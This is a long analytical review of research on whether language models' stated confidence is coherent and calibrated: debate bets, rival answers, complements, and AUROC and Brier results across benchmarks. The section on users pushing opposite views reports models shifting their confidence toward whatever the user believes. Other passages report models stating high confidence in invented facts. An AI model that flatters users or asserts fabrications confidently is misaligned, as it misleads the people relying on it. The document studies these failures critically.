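*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports the experiment most like Arcesilaus's own teaching. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, held 60 debates on six policy motions. Each debate had opening, rebuttal and final rounds, and in each round the two models saw all earlier speeches but not the one their opponent was writing. After every speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. In 61.7% of the debates, both models' final bets were at least 75%.

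The researchers also ran three sets of 60 debates in which each model faced a copy of itself. They always told the model that its opponent was equally capable. In one set they also told it that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another they let the debaters see each other's bets.

| Debaters | Average opening bet | Average final bet | Debates in which both ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
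| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the odds were even | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, with public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Prasad and Nguyen could not establish who had won, because their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. But the main finding does not depend on who won. One side wins each debate, so the average chance of winning is 50%, and an average final bet of 83.3% is about 33 points too high. The researchers go too far in calling it logically impossible for both sides to be so confident. Each debater has read its own final speech but not its opponent's, so two well-calibrated debaters could occasionally both be optimistic, though not on average.

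The final bets of different models totalled about 167% per debate, so the average gap between opponents was at most 33 points. Their confidence in winning was therefore fairly close to equal, but a debater can expect to win without believing its side is right, as a barrister can when she believes her client is guilty. The researchers also assigned the models their sides, so a high bet may be part of playing a determined debater.

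There is some evidence that a model keeps its own leaning when it is assigned a side to argue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively when the assigned side agrees with their prior beliefs. Colangelo and Galli, in a 2026 essay in *EMBO Reports*, warn that language models can defend a hypothesis and its opposite with equal eloquence. Even if that is right, a model that argues equally well for both could still be more confident in one of them.

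When the prompt gave the odds, the models' opening bets averaged exactly 50%, perhaps only because they repeated the number in the prompt. But the average still rose by 7 points during the debate, even though nothing had changed the odds. A prompt that gave no number but asked models to consider why the opponent could win, as well as why they would, reduced the average rise to 3 points, compared with 10 or 11 in the debates without stated odds. College debaters in an earlier study showed a similar bias at the start, putting their chances of winning at 65% on average.

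In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discussed questions about cause and effect in order to agree on the correct answer rather than to win. Neither model ever reported confidence below 60%, so whenever they disagreed, their confidence in incompatible answers added up to at least 120%. A model that defended its answer against criticism did not become less confident in it. In 577 cases, the model that spoke first was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer that the discussion then corrected.

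These cases clearly support the weak premise, that some false beliefs are held with as much conviction as true ones. They are weaker evidence for the strong premise, because two different models can confidently disagree without either contradicting itself. The debates between copies of the same model are better evidence for it, but they measured how strongly each copy expected to win. Nobody seems to have rerun the debates with current frontier models, so the high bets may not be typical of them.

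### Confidence in rival answers

A model can also be asked about several answers to the same factual question, with no contest and no assigned side. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of the actor Kang Ji-hwan. A model that knows nothing about him might state 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate session, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990. These add up to 120%, but coherent confidences in the two claims could total at most 100%, and could total less because both claims could be false.

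The researchers correct such figures by dividing each one by the total:

corrected confidence = confidence in the answer / max(1, total confidence in the answer and its rivals)

For the two birth years, this gives 0.6 / 1.2 = 50% each. If the model also stated 60% for 1975, 1985 and 1995, the total would be 3 and each year would get 20%. For a famous person, it might state 95% for the right year and 1% for each of four others. The total is then 0.99, so the denominator stays at 1 and the 95% does not change. The correction therefore lowers confidence only when the model also gives rival answers enough confidence to push the total above 1. Two answers may be different wordings of the same thing, so the researchers use another program to give less weight to rivals that repeat one another or do not contradict the original answer.

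They tested the idea on 1,000 trivia questions with Qwen3-8B, measuring confidence by P(True). For each question they generated ten candidate answers and added up the model's confidence in them. On average, the total was higher for questions the model had answered wrongly. Some of these questions had totals near zero, as they should if the model recognised none of the candidates, but others had very high totals. Many correctly answered questions also had totals above one. The researchers' explanation is that an educated guess can be correct while the model is still uncertain.

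This pattern counts against the strong premise. If the model were equally confident in incompatible answers regardless of how much information it had, its total confidence across them would not depend on whether it was right. But contradictory confidence is more common where the model has little information, so it is a warning sign. The researchers' full method averages the corrected confidence with agreement among repeated answers. Compared with the best alternative, it lowered calibration error by an average of 0.077 on trivia questions and 0.092 on harder factual ones. With ten calls to the model, it did better than agreement alone did with 100.

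The correction assumes that a model inflates its confidence in all the rival answers by the same factor. That is plausible for two arbitrary birth years, but less plausible when one wrong answer is a common misconception. If a model gives the misconception 95% and the other answers almost nothing, its confidences already add up to about one, so the correction barely changes the 95% even though the answer is wrong.

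Matta and colleagues found much larger totals with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 difficult factual questions, grouped the answers that meant the same thing and summed the model's confidence across the groups. The totals for stated confidence differed from 1 by 5.055 on average, so the model's confidence in its competing answers added up to about 600%. With P(True), the average difference was 4.132. Confidence measured by agreement automatically totals 1, because it is each answer's share of the samples.

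This result comes the closest of these to equal conviction. The model's stated confidence was usually near 100%, whichever answer it was rating. Such saturation is common in smaller models. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), between 78.5% and 95.6% of confidence scores from three small models were exactly 100. A model that gives every claim a score of 100 is equally confident in each claim and its negation, so its scores can't distinguish between them.

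Saturation can also make a model look more coherent than it is. Matta and colleagues tested coherence with two-step questions, such as who governed the city where a certain painter was born. If the model already knows the city, only the second step remains, so its confidence should not fall. Stated confidence broke this rule in only 4.9% of cases, but that is no evidence that the model reasons consistently about the two steps, because a model that says 100% both times can't break the rule. Agreement, which varied more, broke it in 31% of cases, though some of those violations may be due to chance, since a share based on 16 samples can easily move by an eighth.

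### Whether the mention of a claim is evidence

Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that high confidence in both birth years may not be strictly irrational, because one prompt mentions 1980 and the other mentions 1990. If people tend to ask about true claims, the mention of a year is some evidence that that year is correct.

To make the defence exact, suppose that 60% of the birth years users mention are correct, and that the model knows nothing else about the people. It should then state 60% confidence in whichever year a user mentions, and it would be perfectly calibrated over all its users. Someone who asked in separate sessions whether the same person was born in 1980 or in 1990 would get 60% for each year, but the two replies together would not break the rules of probability, because each is conditional on a different prompt.

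The defence fails when a researcher asks about every candidate year, because a year's appearance in the prompt is then no evidence for it. The same 60% that was calibrated for ordinary users is too high for the test set. The defence also fails for a user who picks a year at random. It explains how a sensible policy could produce contradictory figures, but it does not make those figures reliable for someone who asks the model about a doubtful claim.

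### Claims and their complements

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested pairs in which exactly one claim had to be true. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) studied simulations of public opinion, in which a model repeatedly updates its probability for a claim after seeing its own last figure and those of its neighbours. They used three models with three or four billion parameters. They reversed the claim and replaced every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p. The new prompt contained the same information, so the model's probabilities for the two claims should have summed to one. In 2,304 cases from a simulation with Qwen3-4B, they summed to 1.18 on average.

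The researchers also built 24 small worlds with two possible outcomes each, such as a token that is either red or blue. All three models failed on these too. Reversing the claim changed the answer two to ten times as much as rewording it did, so ordinary sensitivity to phrasing does not fully explain the failure. Repeated sampling did not remove the failure.

Incoherence of this kind has a definite cost. Suppose the model gives "red" 70% and "blue" 48%, a total of 1.18. One can repair the figure for red by averaging 70% with the 52% that the answer about blue implies, which gives 61%. For a fixed pair of answers, the repair lowers the average Brier score of the two by

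(total − 1)² / 4

or 0.0081 here, whichever colour the token is. The gain is certain but small, and the repaired figure can still be worse than the better of the two originals. When Imel and Qi fed repaired figures back into the simulation, the final result beat the better wording for only one of the three models.

A model whose confidence in two contradictory claims totals 1.18 can still be much more confident in the true one. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, give more detail about individual pairs. They compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, and asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not, which made 480 pairs.

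| Source of the probability | Average distance of the total from 1 | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated confidence | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of the first token | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |

If Qwen were equally confident in both claims of every pair, its two answers would always be on the same side of 50% or both exactly 50%. They were on the same side in only 57 of the 480 pairs (12%). About 70% of its answers were either 95% or 5%, so it typically gave one claim high confidence and the other low confidence. The strong premise is false by a wide margin for this model on these questions. Qwen's errors were large but fairly rare, and Jev made smaller errors more often.

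In the bottom row of the table, which uses the probability of "yes" or "no" as the first token, the same Qwen model rejected both claims in two fifths of the pairs. Its stated confidence erred in the opposite direction, toward accepting both, which makes it harder to say what the model believes. Li and colleagues conclude that some of the incoherence comes from how researchers extract the probability. The same must be true of any equal confidence in contradictory claims that researchers find.

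Larger models have done better, though not always under the same conditions. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 how likely Trump and Biden were to win particular states in the 2020 US election, and told it to answer as if the result were unknown. Its probabilities for the two candidates added up to almost exactly 100%, with an average error of less than 0.01 percentage points. People who answered the same questions before the election were off by about 25 points.

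GPT-5 gave the two candidates unequal confidence, with Trump 84 points ahead of Biden in Montana and Biden 39 points ahead of Trump in Michigan. Its average figures for six states cover twelve claims, six true and six false. Comparing them with the actual results gives an AUROC of 35/36, or 0.97, because its only error was slightly favouring Trump in Georgia. If the strong premise were true, the AUROC would be 0.5.

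That comparison partly tests memory, because GPT-5 was trained on text written after the election and may not have been able to ignore it. The sums are also less impressive than they look, because GPT-5 could see its earlier answers. The researchers asked for the six individual forecasts first and kept the seven most recent questions and answers in the prompt. After forecasting either Biden's or Trump's chance in Ohio, GPT-5 could work out the other's by subtraction.

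Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, removed that help. They asked fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, for probabilities about a stock's return the next day, and put each of the 14 related questions in a separate session. They measured incoherence with a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.70 and its negation 0.48, someone can sell it a bet on each at those prices, with each bet paying 1 if it wins. The seller collects 1.18 and pays out exactly 1, because exactly one of the bets must win. The profit is 0.18 on two bets, or 0.09 per unit staked. For a single pair, the profit per unit is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities.

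The guaranteed profit averaged 0.002 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. The Claude and GPT-5.6 models fell between the two. A single pair of contradictory claims would give the lower figure if the model's confidence in the two claims totalled 1.004, and the higher figure if it totalled about 1.40. No model was perfectly coherent, but 1.004 is close enough to 1 for almost any practical purpose.

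When the researchers put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, its remaining incoherence almost disappeared. Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence across sessions, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five attempts. The model seems able to make its figures consistent when it gets the related questions together, but nothing prompts it to do so when it gets only one. People have a similar advantage when they hear both sides of a question, as Arcesilaus's listeners did.

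Confidence expressed in words raises the same problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the percentages that models and people assign to opposite phrases such as "likely" and "unlikely". Neither group's percentages summed to exactly 100%, but the models' came closer.

The objection that most of the tested models are small or old is partly justified. The largest failures come from small models or from models released in 2025, and the better results from GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B suggest that language models need not be almost equally confident in contradictory claims. But the experiments differ in more than model size, and even the strongest models Andrews and Sarkar tested were somewhat incoherent.

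### When users push opposite views

A model may give different answers to a user who believes a claim and a user who denies it, so it could be confident in contradictory claims even if it is coherent when nobody expresses an opinion. Changing an answer is reasonable if the user has supplied evidence, so researchers have to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of pressure. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) does this by adding a relevant fact, a demand from someone such as a manager, both, or neither, and comparing the resulting probabilities.

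Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured the effect of opinion across 18 models. They took 349 factual claims and wrote 32 prompts for each, some sceptical and some credulous, while screening out new evidence. Other models then estimated how much confidence in the claim the prompt and the reply each expressed. The researchers fitted a line for each claim:

log-odds of the reply = a + b × log-odds of the prompt

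The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). They are zero at 50%, fall without limit as p approaches 0%, and rise without limit as p approaches 100%. The score is the average of b, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the reply does not depend on the user's opinion, and a score of 100 means the reply moves as far as the user's opinion does.

In conversation, the flagship models current in August 2026 scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, with scores from 17 to 70 and Claude Fable 5 at 19. The researchers counted only tasks where the claim's truth clearly mattered.

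The table converts these scores into contradictory confidence, assuming that the model would express 50% confidence to a neutral user, that one user seems 90% sure the claim is true, and that another seems 90% sure it is false.

| Score | Confidence in the claim, to the believer | Confidence in its negation, to the denier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 19 | 60% | 60% | 121% |
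| 28 | 65% | 65% | 130% |
| 70 | 82% | 82% | 165% |

At a score of 70, each user receives strong support for their own view, and the two views contradict each other. This is the nearest modern equivalent of the Britannica's "contradictory convictions". But the result depends heavily on the model's initial confidence. If the model would express 95% confidence to a neutral user, a score of 28 means 97% to the believer and 91% to the denier, provided that the slope is the same for such claims. The denier is then told that the negation has a 9% chance. Users' opinions lead the model to express equal confidence in contradictory claims mainly where it had little confidence either way, which agrees with what Wang and Stengel-Eskin found for rival answers.

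Users can also influence a model without taking a side. Andrews and Sarkar added to their stock questions a note in which the user admits to knowing little about forecasting but has a gut feeling of around 70%. They used the same note when asking about an event and about its complement. A model that moves towards 70% in both cases will give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. This note was among those that increased incoherence most, and irrelevant details could increase it by a factor of ten. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a measurable effect.

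In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) studied models' choices instead of their confidence. They showed six models moral disputes from Reddit, with a suggestion that the poster was or was not in the wrong, and compared how often the models condemned the poster after each suggestion. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the two rates. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which corresponds to condemning the poster 3.3 times as often after a suggestion of guilt as after a suggestion of innocence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times as often.

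Telling the models not to be sycophantic did not work reliably and made some of them worse. It worked better to ask them to work out what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. On a set of contested yes-or-no questions, this brought most scores close to zero, although Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict the user, did so even more. Guo and Cui saw similar overcorrection when they instructed small models to resist pressure. The answers of a model that systematically contradicts its users depend on what they think as much as the answers of one that agrees with them.

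### Why a model can contradict itself and still be calibrated

A model whose confidence in two contradictory claims adds up to more than 100% may still be well calibrated on the answers it chooses. Suppose it answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 80 right. It states 80% confidence in each answer it chose and, in separate sessions, 60% confidence in each answer it rejected.

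| Claims rated | Number | Stated confidence | Number true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| The answers it rejected | 100 | 60% | 20 |

The model's two confidence figures for each question total 140%, which is incoherent. The model is still perfectly calibrated on its own answers. All of the calibration error is in the answers it rejects, which it gives 60% confidence but which are right 20% of the time. The calibration error over all 200 claims is 0.20.

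The strong premise also fails for this model. A random truth has an 80% chance of being one of the model's own answers, and a random falsehood has an 80% chance of being one it rejected. The truth therefore has higher confidence in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of comparisons, and the two are tied in 32%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Among the model's own answers alone, the stated confidence is always 80%, so the AUROC is only 0.5. The higher AUROC comes from the model's choice of answers, because its stated confidence doesn't distinguish the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

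Ordinary training may improve a model's calibration on its own answers while leaving it overconfident in rival ones, because methods such as RLCR don't directly penalize the confidence the model would have stated in a rival answer.

A model's stated confidence can be a very good guide to whether its answers are correct and still change with the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two models' stated confidence in their answers to 100 trivia questions. But when they used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, the stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and for between 4% and 9% of answers it crossed a threshold of 80%.

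Choosing an answer and rating it are not always as neatly separate as in the invented example. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared ten candidate answers for each trivia question, and the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to produce was also the one it rated highest in only 592 of 1,000 cases.

The wording of a question determines which of these abilities the model uses. When a user asks "When was Kang Ji-hwan born?", the model chooses among all the years it might give, and its confidence applies to the year it chose. When a user asks "Was he born in 1980?", the model judges that year without comparing it with others. If it knows little about him, it may tell one user it is 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and another that it is 60% confident that he was born in 1990.

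## Whether stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones

Someone who asks a model an open question usually sees one answer and one confidence figure. Studies from 2026 disagree about whether answers with higher confidence are right more often. A correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one about 95% of the time in one study, but only about 30% of the time in another, which is worse than chance. The researchers tested different models and asked very different questions, and the choice of questions seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

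### ConfidenceBench and the guessing baseline

For their benchmark, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that models could not learn the answers in training. Fifty test spatial reasoning, for example by asking where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Fifty require exact calculation, and fifty ask for a particular word in a famous book. The other fifty ask about things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times.

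A system that guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, and five models scored worse than the guesser. The comparison favors the guesser, because the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.1875 for a system that is right 25% of the time and 0.24 for one that is right 60% of the time.

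A fairer baseline is the constant predictor, which always states the model's accuracy, a, as its confidence and scores a(1 − a). The last column of the table gives this score for the two leading models, the five models that scored worse than the guesser, and a human volunteer.

| Test-taker | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
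| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worse than the guesser but better than their own constants, so their stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better by stating the same confidence for every answer. Overconfidence alone could produce that result, but Flash-Lite's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, since its accuracy hardly rose with its stated confidence.

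The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Its Brier score differs from that of Claude Opus 4.6 only after the third decimal place, which is weak evidence for the claim. The difference is clearer when each model is compared with its constant. Opus 4.6 improved on its constant by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040, so Opus's confidence figures added about twice as much. Gemini's Brier score was still close to Opus's because Gemini got more answers right.

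The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. It can't show how models compare with people in general.

### Trivia questions and repeated mistakes

The highest AUROCs come from easy questions. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, but the models got 91% and 92% of the answers right, so these figures depend on nine and eight mistakes respectively. Each of DeepSeek's mistakes accounts for a ninth of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers that AUROC compares. If one mistake had moved from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top, DeepSeek's AUROC would have dropped to about 0.845.

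Agreement between an answer and three further answers to the same question separated right from wrong less well, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. For four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers repeated the mistake. For example, one model kept attributing something to the wrong boxer. These are confident errors, and they further support the weak premise.

Agreement is sometimes the stronger measure. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared it with stated confidence using ten samples per question instead of three. On one benchmark, agreement had the higher AUROC for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.870 against 0.774), Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.909 against 0.882) and Qwen3.5 397B (0.919 against 0.827). Stated confidence had the higher AUROC for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.895 against 0.865). Three samples leave many answers tied, so using ten probably explains part of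 the difference. More samples do not help detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

Longer texts show the same mixture of useful and misplaced confidence. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The model's confidence averaged 92% for claims that the articles supported and 83% for claims that they contradicted, so a reader would be right to trust the more confident claims more. But the articles contradicted only five claims, and the model had given one of those a confidence of at least 90%.

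### Newer models

*EarthRecord* (2026) includes figures for much more recent models. It tests how well AI agents answer questions about changes on the Earth's surface, using four decades of satellite images. The agents state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer.

| Model | AUROC | Answers with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 1.9% | 100% |
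| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 54.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 45.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 41.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 89.1% | 84.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 20.6% | 80.5% |

High confidence from GPT-6 Astra was very good evidence that its answer to one of these questions was correct, though about one in 90 of its high-confidence answers was wrong. Opus 5.5 made no mistakes when its stated confidence was 90% or above, which is what Zeno wanted from a criterion of truth. But it gave so few answers with that much confidence that its perfect record is weak evidence of how it would perform over thousands of questions.

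Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol have the same AUROC, but their stated confidence levels are distributed very differently. A user who accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence would keep more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and almost none of Opus 5.5's. To make good use of Opus 5.5's ranking, the user would have to choose a lower threshold, which would require knowing which of the model's earlier answers were correct.

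Low stated confidence can also be useful. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who had written a text, with no list of candidates and no web access. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated 25% confidence or more, it named the right person 87% of the time. For comparison, it identified the writers of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews. This shows that a user could discard many bad guesses by ignoring every answer under 25%. It doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is underconfident, because the answers at 25% or more include some near 100%.

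Desai and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5.5 how well it knew various writers, giving it only their names. It later correctly attributed 92% of stories by writers it had said it knew well, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it had said it didn't know at all. These self-reports were about its knowledge of a writer rather than its confidence in a particular answer, but they predicted success very well.

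By contrast, a small study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), asked six models to match three exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. In five of the models, confidence either had no correlation with correctness or was lower for correct matches. When the models received no information about where the texts came from, DeepSeek V4 was more confident than Claude Fable 5 but less accurate. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%.

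Lee used only three texts, and the youngest writer had written the most formal one. The experiment therefore measures how models respond to one misleading clue, repeated over a thousand sessions. It shows that models make confident mistakes, but not how often.

### Hard questions

Models tend to adjust their stated confidence too little when questions get harder. This is clearest in an older result, in which Kim, Kim and Thorne (*From Evidence to Belief*, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 200 trivia questions and 200 school mathematics problems. Its average confidence was 92% on both, but it got 94% of the trivia right and 24% of the mathematics, so it looked well calibrated on the first test and 68 points overconfident on the second. When the researchers supplied a correct explanation with each mathematics problem, accuracy rose to 97% and confidence to 99%.

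A similar effect explains much of the overconfidence reported in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026). Five models with three to seven billion parameters answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question. They got 16% to 29% right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probability they gave to the option they chose. On four easier tests, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as those probabilities, and sometimes better.

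Karmakar and Chatterjee measured calibration but not discrimination, so a model in their audit could have been far too confident overall and still have been more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones. But average stated confidence was around 90%, which left little room for such a difference.

Larger models can also be overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and estimate its chance of settling each one. The model made these estimates before attempting the problems, so they differ from confidence in a finished answer. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's estimates implied that it would settle about 54 of them, but it proved or disproved nine.

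| Estimated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The AUROC was 0.714, so a mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with those the model rated highest. But the percentages were too inaccurate to take literally. The Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by saying 50% every time.

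The researchers probably made the overconfidence worse by telling the model to list only conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. If its estimates for open conjectures were right on average but often too high or too low, the list would still contain too many that were too high. Similarly, a buyer who bids on many houses tends to win the ones he has overvalued.

Newer models do lower their confidence on harder questions. In *EarthRecord*, every model was less confident on questions that required a map than on questions it could answer by calculating from the records. Confidence was 2 to 23 points lower on the map questions, and accuracy was 6 to 28 points lower. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested how well models find unsupported statements in text, and found that calibration depended more on the set of examples than on the model.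 On one type of error, GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%.

Discrimination also varies by benchmark. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, the AUROC of Gemini 3.5 Flash's stated confidence ranged from 0.587 to 0.882 across three benchmarks. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the four models on any one benchmark. A single AUROC for a model is therefore not very informative without a description of the questions.

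### Questions with no answer

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that four models with four to eight billion parameters were most confident when they were making things up, with AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.36. The paper doesn't break this range down by model. The models were moderately confident about ordinary facts, less confident about things nobody could know, such as what was in the next room, and most confident about plausible inventions, such as a medical syndrome with a made-up name.

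An AUROC of 0.28 is still informative. If it held for every kind of question, a user could trust the less confident answers more, and would then correctly rank a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer 72% of the time. But the result depends on the mix of questions, and half of the 200 questions in Mason and Anand's main test had no correct answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 real questions. It gets 80 right, all with 80% confidence, and 20 wrong, all with 60% confidence, so its confidence perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones. If we add some questions about people who don't exist, and the model always answers these with 90% confidence, its most confident answers are now all wrong.

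| Questions about invented people | Share of all questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.80 |
| 20 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.17 |

The model treats the real questions the same way in every row. Whether its confidence is a perfect guide, useless or misleading depends on how often users ask about things that don't exist. Trivia tests contain no such questions, so their high AUROCs do not apply when someone asks about a scientific paper without knowing whether it exists.

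The scoring may also have contributed. Mason and Anand count declining to answer an unanswerable question as correct. If they scored stated confidence the same way, a model that said it had never heard of a syndrome and then reported low confidence would have lowered its AUROC, even though both responses were sensible.

In the same test, the spread of the models' probabilities over possible next tokens distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones better than their stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.757. This signal reversed for citations, because the models produced invented references more fluently than real ones.

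ConfidenceBench found the opposite error, underconfidence, on its unknowable questions. The better models stated 25% confidence, as if guessing, but were right much more often than that, perhaps because careful guessing could rule out some of the options. Their stated confidence still reflected their lack of information, whereas the small models in Mason and Anand's experiment made up an answer. The multiple-choice format may have helped, since every ConfidenceBench question has a correct answer among its four options.

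### Saturation, model size and marking errors

Saturation isn't limited to small models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found a sharp contrast between two leading models. Each model answered 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, three times per question. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, but 21 were wrong, so a 90% threshold would have let through every error.

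Claude Fable 5 was at least 90% confident in 97 answers and got about 95% of them right. It got 18 of the other 26 right, or 69%. A user who could check only 26 answers would find eight of its 13 mistakes by checking those, but fewer than three on average by choosing at random. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5's accuracy at 90% confidence or above fell to 89%.

The evidence that larger models do better is mixed. Within each generation on ConfidenceBench, the larger model had the lower (better) Brier score. But GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, scored 0.133, better than both the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 (0.149) and the full GPT-5 model at its lowest reasoning setting (0.141). Nano's score is hard to interpret because it refused nearly a fifth of the questions, and the researchers treated each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. More reasoning seemed to help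 GPT-5 up to a point. Its score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse (0.121) at the high setting.

Mistakes in marking can also make a model look overconfident. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer given with 99% confidence looks like a serious error. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that their program had marked as incorrect. The program had rejected "Hazell" because the key listed "James Hazell", and the key had the wrong number of Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors. They corrected the marks for four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's, leaving only nine and eight real mistakes, respectively.

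Sánchez had a similar problem. Across six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the harder condition had a stated confidence of at least 80%. That share fell to about 50% under a provisional re-marking that accepted more ways of writing a correct answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a more extreme case on a science test. They asked models to reason before answering, but used a program that read only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%, and nearly all of the loss disappeared when they read the answer from the part of the reply where the model gave it.

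These errors do not account for all the confident mistakes, since many remained after the checks. But they are a reason to be suspicious of a calibration result when nobody has inspected the answers that the model supposedly got wrong.

### Rewording the request

Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in a fixed answer in a separate request. They then tried two other wordings, asking for the probability that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100, and for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from 100%. The shifts in confidence differed by model and by wording.

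| Model | New wording | Average change | Answers that crossed 80%, out of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability correct | 8.4 points | 9 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability incorrect | 4.3 points | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability correct | 5.3 points | 4 |
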